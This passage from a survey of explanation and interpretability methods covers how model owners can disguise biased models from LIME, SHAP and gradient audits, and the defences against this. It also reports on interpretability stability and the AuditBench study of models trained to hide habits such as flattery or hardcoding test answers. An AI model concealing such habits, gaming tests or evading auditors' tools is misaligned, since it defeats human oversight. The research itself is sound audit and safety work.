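There is also no obvious limit on what an owner could do with enough effort. LIME, SHAP and the gradient all depend on how the model behaves away from real data, and the owner can choose that behaviour. The tools use different artificial inputs, so misleading one doesn't automatically mislead another, but an owner who knows which tools the auditor will use can prepare for each of them. The results from Heo and colleagues and from Slack and colleagues mostly cover cases where the owner prepared for one tool and the auditor used another.

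Could an auditor treat disagreement as an alarm? It depends on how often the tools disagree about honest models. Suppose one model in 100 is a disguised one, and two tools disagree about the main reason for 90% of disguised models and 40% of honest ones. If they disagree, the probability of a disguise is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.4} \approx 0.02,$$

which is only double the starting probability. If they disagreed about only 5% of honest models, it would be 0.15. These rates are invented, but Krishna and colleagues found so much ordinary disagreement that the first calculation is probably closer to the truth for many pairs of tools. An auditor would need to know how often her particular pair disagrees about comparable honest models.

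She could have used a much simpler check on the models that Slack and colleagues built. The biased COMPAS model predicted high risk for every African-American defendant and low risk for everyone else, and the version disguised from LIME made the same decisions on every held-out record. Counting decisions by race would have exposed the bias without any explanation tool. The count uses only real records, so the owner can't change the result without changing the decisions. However, it wouldn't show which features produced the difference, and it requires data on race.

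### Defences and what they assume

Dombrowski and colleagues defend against altered inputs by smoothing the network's kinks. They replace each ReLU with *softplus*, a curve that follows the ReLU but bends gradually:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\bigl(1 + e^{\beta x}\bigr).$$

A small $\beta$ gives a gentler bend, and their theorem limits the change in the gradient's direction to an amount proportional to $\beta$. They compute explanations with the smoothed network and predictions with the original. With $\beta$ around 1, the heatmaps of manipulated pictures returned close to the originals. SmoothGrad had a similar effect but needs 10 to 50 passes through the network instead of one.

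An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed explanation directly. Dombrowski and colleagues tried this on 100 pictures and found that the false heatmaps matched their targets less well than without smoothing, so the defence made manipulation harder but didn't stop it. The defence assumes that the attacker can make only small changes to the input and can't alter the model. The smoothed explanation also describes a smoother network than the one that made the prediction.

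SmoothGrad also gave some protection against altered models. Heo and colleagues lost about 10 percentage points of accuracy when they made VGG19 produce convincing false SmoothGrad maps, compared with about 1 point for the other tools (a prediction counted as correct if the right label was among the network's top five). To mislead SmoothGrad, an owner has to change the gradients over a whole neighbourhood of each picture, which is harder to do without changing the predictions. This protection therefore depends on the owner needing to keep accuracy high.

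Another approach is to ignore what the model does away from real data. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that keeps only the part of a gradient-based explanation that lies along the data's surface. For the models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $3x_1 - 2x_2$, this turns all three gradients into $(1/2, 1/2)$, so the owner gains nothing by switching between them. Similarly, conditional Shapley values give the decoy no credit if $x_3$ is independent of the other two features, because no real applicant's result depends on the decoy.

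With this defence, as in the earlier example of income and spending, the analyst can no longer tell which of two matching features the model uses, even if one of them is race. The defence also assumes that she knows where the real data lie, and an owner who supplies both the model and the reference data could mislead her about that.

Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, tried to use the differences between LIME and SHAP as a defence. They first repeated Slack and colleagues' COMPAS experiment and got nearly the same results. How well the disguise works depends on how well the model recognises artificial records. Both teams measured this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model misses artificial records or mistakes real ones for artificial. LIME worked until F1 reached about 0.75 to 0.8, then failed suddenly. SHAP began to fail at about 0.45 to 0.5,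 but gradually.

SHLIME multiplies each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. Chauhan and colleagues report that SHLIME's explanations stayed more than 80% accurate until F1 reached about 0.75, then got worse more slowly than LIME's. LIME's explanations stayed that accurate until about the same point, so SHLIME's advantage is mostly its slower decline.

Multiplying the two tools' scores is a strange way to combine them. If LIME's score for race is 0, as in the example from Slack and colleagues, the product is also 0, whatever SHAP's score is. Someone who wants to hide race therefore has to force only one of the two scores to 0. Multiplication also turns two negative scores into a positive one. In the loan example, tool A gave the applicant's debt −0.3 and tool B gave it −0.4, so the product is +0.12, which wrongly suggests that debt helped her. Chauhan and colleagues chose multiplication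 partly because they took SHAP values to lie between 0 and 1, but SHAP values can be negative.

The SHLIME paper also acknowledges that the method was tested only with models built to mislead LIME or SHAP. None was built to mislead SHLIME itself, so the result assumes that the model's owner doesn't know which tool the auditor will use.

Averaging explanations from several tools relies on a weaker version of that assumption. Vascotto and colleagues cite earlier work on images in which an average of explanations resisted manipulation better when an attacker had misled one of the tools or altered the model. If an attacker changes one of five explanations, the average moves by a fifth as much. Averaging helps only if the attacker can't move most of the other explanations in the same direction, and the elephant pictures show that one manipulation can sometimes move them that way by accident.

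Heo and colleagues also ran a masking test, which doesn't rely on a second explanation tool. They altered pixels in the order a heatmap ranked them, starting with the highest. For a DenseNet121 manipulated to fool Grad-CAM, the original network's heatmaps identified the important pixels about equally well in both networks, so the manipulated network was still using much the same evidence. The false heatmaps were worse than a random order at identifying those pixels. An auditor could compare the false heatmaps with a random order without seeing the original network. But partly altered pictures are artificial, so the check assumes that the owner hasn't prepared the network for them.

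### Deliberate changes and ordinary noise

Slight noise in a picture can also change an explanation. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) added random noise to images of handwritten digits. The predicted probabilities barely moved, but all the explanations changed, and those from LIME and occlusion sometimes changed dramatically.

Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, compared deliberate changes to medical images with ordinary ones. The deliberate changes moved each pixel by at most 2 steps out of 255 and were designed to lower the scores of the highest-ranked features. The ordinary changes were lower contrast, JPEG compression and speckle noise (a grainy pattern that comes from sensors). The table shows how similar the heatmaps of skin photographs were before and after each change, measured by the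 structural similarity index, where 1 means identical. AttnLRP and LibraGrad are methods for transformer networks such as ViT.

| Method and network | Deliberate change | Lower contrast | JPEG compression | Speckle noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++, ResNet50 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| SmoothGrad, ResNet50 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| AttnLRP, ViT | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| LibraGrad, ViT | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

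Deliberate changes did more damage than any ordinary change only for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, and they did the least damage of all for AttnLRP. These comparisons aren't fair, however, because the deliberate changes had to leave the prediction alone and the ordinary ones didn't. JPEG compression cut ResNet50's accuracy from 0.91 to 0.77, and when the prediction changes, the explanation should change too. Lowering the contrast allows a fairer comparison, since ResNet50's accuracy stayed at 0.90. Deliberate changes damaged Grad-CAM++ far more than lower contrast did, while SmoothGrad scored the same under both.

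SmoothGrad's four scores are so close together that they may mostly reflect the method's own random noise. Two runs with different seeds produce different explanations even for the same unaltered picture. If two such runs scored about 0.62, the four changes would have had little effect on SmoothGrad. The results also depend on the measure used. When Repetto and colleagues compared regions instead of individual pixels, Grad-CAM++'s explanations changed less under ordinary noise than SmoothGrad's did.

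An auditor therefore can't infer tampering just because two nearly identical scans get different explanations. She would first have to run the tool several times on the same scan, and then on copies with ordinary noise that leaves the prediction unchanged, to learn how much the explanation normally varies. Even then, the effect of a deliberate change as small as the one Repetto and colleagues used could fall within the normal range for some tools.

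## How the checks fare on tools that read a language model's internals

Feature attributions describe how a model's output depends on its input. *Mechanistic interpretability* looks for explanations inside the model, in the activations that its layers compute. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the text, such as a word's part of speech, from one layer's activations. A *circuit* is a subset of the model's components, and of the connections (edges) between them, that supposedly carries out a task. A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list:

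$$\text{SAE}(h) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\phi\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}\bigr) + b_{\text{dec}} \approx h.$$

The function $\phi$ sets most entries in the list to zero for each input. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one *feature*, and researchers label each feature by summarizing the text that activates it.

The six agreement measures from the loan example compare two rankings of the same features, so they don't carry over to circuits and SAEs, where each run produces its own list. For circuits, researchers mostly use the *Jaccard overlap*, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. Two circuits of four edges that share two of them have an overlap of 2/6, or 0.33. For SAEs, researchers count a feature as shared if the other SAE has one that points in nearly the same direction. Two probes for the same property are easier to compare because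 they predict the same labels, but even perfect agreement between them shows only that the activations contain the information. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers still need to think carefully about what they can conclude from that.

### Probing a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had run a standard analysis that didn't correct for the number of statistical tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from neural networks. Saliency maps, probes, SAEs, circuit searches and causal abstraction (which matches a network's internals to a simpler algorithm) have all produced plausible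 explanations of networks with random weights.

The proposed remedy is a statistical test. The 2018 randomisation test checks whether an explanation changes when the weights do. Here, the tester runs the whole method on many random networks and checks whether it scores higher on the trained one. For example, suppose a probe reads one layer's activations and correctly tells positive film reviews from negative ones 75% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the layer seems to represent sentiment. The tester then trains the same kind of probe on 100 copies of the network with random weights, and 12 of them also reach 75%. The p-value is

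$$\frac{1 + 12}{100 + 1} \approx 0.13,$$

so a score of 75% isn't unusual for a random network. Random layers scramble the words without erasing them, and the probe can learn for itself that "awful" signals a bad review.

These numbers are invented, but real experiments on BERT, an older language model, gave a similar result. Sentiment probes beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but they didn't do significantly better than probes on 100 random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat the random networks significantly only in the middle layers. Where a probe doesn't beat the random networks, its accuracy is poor evidence that the layer computed the information, though the layer may still contain it.

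The choice of random network matters too. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small model, Pythia-160m. The tester randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent words before the first layer. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. After passing through the random layers, they still explained about 38%. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones. This control measures what the trained layers add, but not how much geography the model learned overall, because the embeddings were also trained.

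The test takes little compute but is easy to misuse. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests that 20 random networks can be enough, since the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, or 0.048. That works for a single test, but a researcher who tests all 12 of BERT's layers and applies the simplest correction needs a p-value of at most 0.05/12, which takes at least 239 random networks. Without the correction, she is more likely to get a false positive, as happened in the salmon study.

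### Circuits that are different and equally good

Beating a random network is a weak test of an explanation, because several incompatible explanations can pass it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple example. The input $X$ is 0 or 1, components $A$ and $B$ each copy it, and the network outputs 1 if either copy is 1. Researchers test a circuit by *ablating* everything outside it, which here means setting the other component to 0. The circuit $\{A\}$ reproduces every output, and so does $\{B\}$. Two researchers could therefore report circuits that share no components, and both circuits would pass the test perfectly.

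Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ are the same size. It does help to run a different kind of experiment, in which a researcher forces $A$ to 1 when $X$ is 0. The network then outputs 1, but the circuit $\{B\}$ leaves out $A$ and wrongly predicts 0. Likewise, $\{A\}$ fails when she forces $B$ to 1, and only $\{A, B\}$ passes every test. In a large model, however, nobody knows in advance which experiments will separate the candidates.

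How much circuits differ depends on what the researcher varies. *CircuitKIT* reports overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92 across 12 combinations of model and task when only the random seed changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) varied many settings at once while searching for the circuit that GPT-2 small, an early language model, uses to pick a number greater than another. Across 330 circuits, only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges ever appeared, and seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

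The search was far from random, though. Together, the 330 circuits included only 1.4% of the model's edges. The reported frequencies imply an average circuit of between 45 and 141 edges, and if each circuit had contained 100 edges picked at random, together they would have included about 64%. The settings affected which edges a run selected from a small, fairly stable pool. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also varied many analytic choices and compared the circuits with random ones of the same size. On a measure of instability based on Jaccard overlap, the discovered circuits scored 0.27 and the random ones 0.42.

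The choice of ablation method raises the same problem as the choice of baseline in feature attribution. To ablate a component, a researcher can set its activation to zero or to its average over some dataset. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) reports that the two methods produce circuits of similar size but not always the same circuits. Scores also depend on the ablation method. The circuits in *CircuitKIT* all scored at least 0.91 on a common test that patches activations from one prompt into another. When the testers instead set everything outside the circuit to zero, the same circuits scored between 0.24 and 1.00. Researchers who disagree about a circuit should therefore first compare their ablations.

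Studies disagree on whether different circuits behave alike. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits with an overlap as low as 0.37 produced equivalent outputs, and within a model, overlap was almost unrelated to how well one circuit could do another's job. *Explanation Multiplicity* reports that circuits were functionally almost uncorrelated, with a kappa of 0.015 (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Both results may hold, because the first paper compares circuits found on different inputs and the second compares circuits found with different analytic choices. In either case, researchers need to test what circuits do as well as which edges they share.

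A researcher who finds the same components twice may still learn little about a task, because circuits for different tasks can also overlap heavily. Such circuits fail Schuster and Boge's criterion, which requires explanations of clearly different cases to differ. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for different tasks in the Gemma 2 models. With one popular search method, circuits made of whole components had overlaps of 0.62 to 1.00 for any two tasks. The circuit for Boolean logic was identical to the one for working out which person in a sentence receives something. When the circuits were made of single neurons, overlaps between tasks were at most 0.19, except for two closely related sets of exam questions.

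### Features that change with the seed

SAEs are less stable than circuits when only the seed changes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features each on the same data from one part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The SAEs shared just 30% of their features. SAEs that keep a fixed number of the strongest features (TopK) depended more on the seed than an older design based on ReLU. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, rather than a list of the features that the model "truly" uses.

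Overlap also depends on training, so that 30% isn't a fixed property of Llama. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) counts a feature as matched if the other SAE has one whose cosine similarity to it is above 0.9 (an angle of less than about 26 degrees).

| SAEs compared | Training activations | Share of features matched |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 features, different seeds | about 200 million | 0.198 |
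| 2,048 features, different seeds | about 101 million | 0.307 |
| 16,384 features, different seeds | 12,288, reused many times | 0.00004 |
| 2,048 features, different seeds | 12,288, reused many times | 0.0034 |

Overlap between seeds rose with more training, but it fell to 0.300 for two SAEs that started from identical weights and saw the data in a different order. A researcher who stopped training early could therefore report high or low consistency depending on whether her SAEs had the same starting weights.

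Features that fail to match may still describe the same part of the activations. Suppose one SAE learns the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and another learns $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$. The highest cosine between them is 0.71, so no features match at a cutoff of 0.9, although both pairs span the same plane. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that, across 96 seeds, individual unstable features rarely recurred but the subspaces they spanned did. Krishna and colleagues saw something similar with photographs, where tools agreed about regions but disagreed about pixels. A claim that information about dates lies somewhere in the plane could therefore hold with a new seed even if a claim about one particular "date feature" might not.

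### Rewording the prompt

Testers can also run adversarial tests on these tools by rewording a prompt and checking whether the active features change. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) did this for SAEs and *transcoders* on five models. Transcoders imitate the computation of one of the model's layers instead of reconstructing its activations. The table shows the Jaccard overlap between the 20 most active features before and after rewording, averaged over layers, for three of the models.

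| Model and tool | One synonym | All content words replaced | Full paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, SAE | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

Two lists of 20 features with an overlap of 0.13 share four or five of them. In one example, a prompt about culturing a pathogen activated features about pathogens. After a synonym swap, the strongest features were about workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on them would have let the request through.

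This test is harder to interpret than the image tests, which left the network's labels unchanged. Replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-word prediction in 21% of cases. The synonyms came from WordNet, a dictionary database, and a synonym for one sense of a word can be wrong for another. Some of the features therefore *should* have changed. A fairer test would keep only the rewordings that leave the model's output nearly unchanged.

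Ladner and Althoff also tried to prove limits on how far these tools can depart from the model. For an SAE, the closest counterpart to the completeness check on attributions is its reconstruction error. Ladner and Althoff call an SAE $\delta$-equivalent to the model on a set $\mathcal{H}$ of activation vectors if

$$\max_i\,\bigl|h_i - \text{SAE}(h)_i\bigr| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \text{ in } \mathcal{H}.$$

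Testing prompts one at a time can show only that the worst error is at least a certain size. A verifier, a program that calculates with whole sets of vectors at once, can prove that the worst error is no larger than some value. For the SAE on GPT-2's layer 1, the verifier proved a bound below 1, about as large as the differences that rewording caused in the model's own activations. Errors were larger in later layers. The verifier's weakness can't fully explain this, because the errors Ladner and Althoff found by attacking the SAE grew too.

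Ladner and Althoff don't prove that mechanistic interpretability is impossible, despite their paper's title. Training an SAE to account for the verifier's bounds cut the proven error at layer 6 by about 90%. Even so, they could prove survival under every rewording in the set for only two or three of the top 20 features, though the true number could be higher.

The guarantees also depend on the set $\mathcal{H}$. The verifier can't yet follow a set of prompts through a whole language model, so Ladner and Althoff built a separate set for each layer from the activations of reworded prompts and all the mixtures of them. Many of these mixtures match no real sentence, which makes the bounds looser. The guarantees don't cover a rewording whose activations fall outside the set. The results cover small models one layer at a time, so they don't show how far an explanation of a whole model could be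 wrong.

### Planted rules and hidden behaviours

Tests with known answers apply most directly to tools that read a model's internals. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten fields of information. Each copy followed a secret decision tree that used one to four of the fields. Some copies also learned to explain their decisions accurately, others learned to give a false explanation, and the rest learned no explanation.

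A second language model saw ten decisions and the output of one tool, guessed the rule, and predicted the remaining decisions. The table gives its average accuracy in percent, with margins of error of about two points.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | Accurate explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching (gradient-based) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
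| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| What the model says about its reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |

The logit lens is a simpler version of the tuned lens. Only the gradient-based tools consistently helped. When a model explained itself honestly, asking it worked at least as well as using tools to read its internals.

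Part of the reason is that the tools measure different things. For five of the fields, Zhong and colleagues checked what the tools' scores depended on. Whether a field was part of the secret rule accounted for an extra 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but only an extra 2% in the logit lens's. The logit lens's scores depended more on which field was being scored, which accounted for 47% of their variation. The logit lens was detecting that the prompt mentioned, say, the car's colour, whether or not the colour affected the decision. Treating its output as a list of reasons would be the same mistake as reading an attribution as advice on what to change.

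SAEs may have been at a disadvantage because Zhong and colleagues used ones that other researchers had trained for the original Gemma model. These SAEs might have lacked features for the planted rules. The gains from gradients are also modest. A program that took a vote among decision trees that fit the ten examples, without using the model's internals, scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions. Knowing that the secret rule was a decision tree helped nearly as much as the best internal tool, but an auditor of a deployed model wouldn't know that.

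In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted vaguer behaviours in a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They made 56 versions, each with one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained each version not to admit its habit. An AI investigator could chat with a version and use at most one extra tool before making ten guesses about the habit. With chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without needing access to the model's internals. It used a helper model to write many varied openings of texts for the target to complete. An internal tool that pushed the model's activations towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%, partly because the model then reported faults it didn't have.

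The tools' results also depended heavily on how the model learned the habit. When the model had learned it from documents describing it, and had only the weaker training against confessing, five internal tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. Against models with the stronger training, internal tools did slightly worse than chat alone. So a tool that does well in a known-answer test on one kind of model may not do well on another. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that nobody knows whether success on planted behaviours transfers to behaviours that arise naturally.

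Sheshadri and colleagues' individual cases offer some support for cross-checking. One of the easier models was sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator found this habit in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with an SAE, and 14 with *activation oracles*, language models trained to describe activations in words. Two internal tools therefore pointed to the same correct answer. But no internal tool helped with the model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. Making that model write the user's side of the conversation exposed the habit in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the version. An auditor whose internal tools all find nothing therefore can't rule out a hidden habit.

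Even when a tool's output is correct, an investigator may fail to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test answers. The SAE surfaced features about competitive programming, but the investigator asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Similarly, in the earlier study, people sometimes recommended the model even after seeing attribution maps highlight the wrong background.

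### Rerunning the research

Checking that two programs return the same numbers is harder for a mechanistic study than for a single attribution method, because a study involves a long chain of coding choices as well as differences between libraries such as TransformerLens and NNsight. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI system, MechEvalAgent, to rerun whole studies. It takes a study's plan, code, data and report, and uses a checklist to assess whether the conclusions follow from the results, whether the code runs and a fresh replication gets the same numbers, and whether the findings hold for a new model or new data. It runs three times, and an item passes only if it passes every time.

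Bai and colleagues tried MechEvalAgent on 30 pieces of research: ten replications of published work by an AI agent, ten open-ended projects by the agent, and ten human-written repositories. MechEvalAgent agreed with human experts on more than 80% of checklist items. It caught 67 of the 87 failures that the experts found and reported 51 others that the experts had missed. Versions that couldn't run the code agreed with the experts only about 45% of the time.

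The experts were three of the paper's authors, and only one of them reviewed each project. The pass rule also makes false alarms more likely. If a single run wrongly fails a sound item 5% of the time, at least one of three runs will fail it about 14% of the time. Some of the 51 extra failures could therefore be mistakes, although the experts gave the system's judgments in a single run an average rating above 4.7 out of 5.

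One case shows why running the code matters. The AI agent had replicated a study of how a model completes acronyms, and reported a correlation of 0.66 between its circuit's outputs and the model's. The agent's code had used only the first 20 examples. MechEvalAgent's rerun used them all and gave 0.72. The human expert noticed nothing wrong. The two results hardly conflict, because if 0.66 is an ordinary correlation across 20 examples, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.85. The problem is that the agent didn't disclose the subset, so a reader would have thought the 0.66 much more precise than it was.

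Other failures were worse. In one project, the agent claimed strong support for a circuit that retained −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning it favoured the wrong answer. In another, ablating the agent's circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components, so the circuit failed a basic control.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public platform for doing this kind of checking continuously. Researchers could post replications, negative results and criticisms of published studies at any time, and the community would turn the lessons into guidelines. Software would also track which claims depend on which assumptions, and would warn everyone following a claim if an assumption behind it proved false. The main example is two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of how small networks learn operations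 from group theory, a branch of algebra. A third paper found that both were partly right, but that their methods had made the results impossible to compare directly.

That example also counts slightly against the proposal, because ordinary publication resolved the conflict, although two years passed between the first paper and the third. Lan and colleagues accept that formal standards could discourage unusual research, and want the guidelines to cover only minimum requirements. They also acknowledge that the platform needs active users, which it doesn't have yet. Reviewing takes time that researchers could spend on new papers. Bai and colleagues' experts averaged 2.2 hours per project, while MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes for the agent's projects and about an hour for human-written ones.

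## What is gained by disclosing who explains, to whom and with which settings

A bank that has to explain why it refused a loan has an interest in which reason it gives, because the applicant can use a reason that looks unlawful or arbitrary to contest the decision. People who hold the fourth view therefore don't believe an explanation until they know who made it, for whom and with which settings.

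In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish two contexts. In a *cooperative* context, everyone wants the same thing, as when developers debug their own model. In an *adversarial* context, the explainer and the recipient have opposing interests, as the bank and the applicant do. They argue that explanation tools can be useful in cooperative contexts but are pointless or harmful in adversarial ones, because the explainer can steer the result in four ways without faking anything.

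| What the bank chooses | Example |
|---|---|
| Method | For one person in census data, SHAP gave age a large contribution, while DiCE gave capital gains the largest |
| Parameters | LIME's scores depend on the size of the neighbourhood and the number of altered inputs |
| Model | Linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions about diabetes, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently |
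| Reference data | In a toy example with two groups of people, comparing a person with everyone instead of her own group moved almost all the credit to another feature |

DiCE searches for *counterfactual explanations*, which describe a change that would have reversed the decision, such as earning 10,000 euros more. On the German Credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 of these for each person, so a bank could choose the one hardest to contest.

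The freedom to choose an explanation method and its settings can make it easier to hide an unwelcome reason. Suppose a bank's model marks applicants down for their age, and the bank can choose among three methods with four reasonable sets of parameters each. Each of the 12 possible explanations has a 0.8 chance of including age among its top three reasons. If the explanations were independent, the chance that all 12 included age would be $0.8^{12} \approx 0.07$, so the bank could find at least one without age for 93% of applicants. With one fixed setup, it could do so for 20%. Real explanations overlap, so the gain would be smaller.

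The applicant can't detect the selection because she sees only one decision and one explanation, and has neither the model nor the data. According to Bordt and colleagues, under official guidance on the European Union's data protection law, companies should find simple ways to convey their reasoning but don't necessarily have to disclose the algorithm. Knowing the settings wouldn't be enough, because she would also have to show that the bank should have used different ones. Sanity checks can rule out unreasonable methods, but Bordt and colleagues see no way to prove that one reasonable explanation is more correct than another.

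Bordt and colleagues anticipate the objection that SHAP and DiCE measure different things, so nobody should expect them to match. They reply that this is their point. A developer who uses both tools can learn two things about her model, but the bank can use both and send the applicant whichever result it prefers. The experiments used public datasets and no lender's real letters, so they don't show how often lenders do this.

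### Whose question the explanation answers

Disclosing the audience matters even when nobody has a motive to mislead. *Explanation for Whom?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, starts with a developer and a regulator who read the same attribution plot carefully and still disagree about whether it explains anything. Measures such as faithfulness and stability cover how the plot relates to the model but not how it relates to the reader's question.

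*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question and describes such questions as contrastive, meaning they ask why one thing happened instead of another. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) uses the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's version, in which the question is why $P$ is true rather than the other members of a set $X$. An answer $A$ must also be relevant to that question, written $R(A, \langle P, X \rangle)$. An analyst who doesn't know the reader's $X$ may therefore correctly answer a question the reader didn't ask.

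Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, sort readers into subjects of a decision, operators who act on it, validators such as auditors, and developers. For the refused applicant, their questions might be:

| Reader | Why did the model refuse her… | What would answer the question |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | when a slightly different application would have succeeded? | Changes that reverse the decision, checked by running the model |
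| Loan officer | when it approves most applicants? | Contributions measured against approved applicants |
| Auditor | when it would have approved a man with the same file? | The model's output with only the sex changed |
| Developer | when last month's version approved her? | A comparison of the two versions on her record |

*Explanation for Whom?* proposes keeping all such answers in one record. It calls a record *hospitable* if several legitimate questions about a case each have a marked answer drawn from the same decision, and the record shows where the answers diverge. With such a record, the bank couldn't present its answer to the loan officer's question as an answer to the auditor's. Someone would still have to decide which questions are legitimate, and if the bank decided, it could omit the auditor's.

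Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji (2026), in *Emergent, not Immanent*, make a more radical argument for disclosing the observer. They criticise the assumption that an explanation is *immanent*, meaning that it already exists inside the model and a tool only has to uncover it. They draw instead on the theorist Karen Barad, who extended Niels Bohr's claim that what physicists observe depends on their measuring apparatus. On this reading explanations are *emergent*: the model, the tool, the interpreter and the context produce them together. Morreale and colleagues write one such reading as

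$$\delta_i = D(M, A_i, H_i, C_i),$$

where $M$ is the model, $A_i$ the tool (the "apparatus"), $H_i$ the human and $C_i$ the context. A person arrives at an explanation by comparing several readings. Each tool makes an *agential cut*, a boundary that makes some things visible and excludes others, and researchers are responsible for the cuts they make. The paper gives no way to calculate $D$, so the formula only summarises the idea.

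In one example from circuit research, researchers had grouped several internal features of a language model under the label "Michael Jordan". Some of those features responded more strongly to Indiana Jones, Michael Jackson or air conditioners than to Michael Jordan. The researchers had chosen the label by looking for a pattern they recognised in the model's activations. A reader who knows this can judge the label better than one who sees only the finished diagram.

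An explanation depends on choices made by the person who produces it, even though the model's computation doesn't depend on who looks at it. The bank's network multiplies the same numbers whether an auditor or an applicant is watching. The Shapley values of $x_1x_2$ at $(2, 3)$ with baseline $(1, 1)$ are $(2, 3)$ for everyone, but someone had to choose the Shapley value and that baseline. Once those choices are stated, the answer is fixed and anyone can check it. *Position: Interpretability Is a Bidirectional Communication Problem* requires an explanation to be faithful to the model, understandable to the interpreter and effectively communicated, and only the last two requirements depend on the reader.

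This reply justifies disclosure without the stronger claim that no explanation exists before someone interprets the model. That claim is hard to reconcile with tests that use planted rules. If a model's decisions depend on a car's price and not on its colour, they depended on price before anyone ran a tool, and a tool that reports colour is wrong. Morreale and colleagues could correctly answer that "price" and "colour" are human categories, but changing the price would still change the decision. They also accept a form of cross-checking, writing that candidate explanations gain credibility where different methods repeatedly converge. Their framework is conceptual, and they illustrate it with an imagined, untested interface for a music generator.

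### Ten items for one sentence

Sarpong and Commey turned the demand for disclosure into a ten-item checklist in July 2026. The table applies it to a typical incomplete report, "SHAP shows income mattered most".

| Item | What to report | What the sentence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Model, training data, output and input | Which version of the model? The probability of default or its log-odds? One applicant or an average over many? |
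| R2 | What counts as a feature, and any processing before display | Is the debt-to-income ratio part of "income"? Did the analyst drop the signs? |
| R3 | Baseline or reference data | Compared with whom? |
| R4 | Value function or perturbation distribution | Did the tool fill in absent features interventionally or conditionally? |
| R5 | Path or sampling strategy | TreeSHAP or KernelSHAP? How many samples? |
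| R6 | Mathematical properties the method has and lacks | Do the scores add up to the change in output? |
| R7 | Approximation error, seeds and uncertainty | Would income still come first with another seed? |
| R8 | Results of a sanity check | Do the scores change when a tester randomises the model? |
| R9 | A measure of faithfulness and one of stability | Do the highest-ranked features really move the output? |
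| R10 | Known failure modes that apply | Is income correlated with another feature? |

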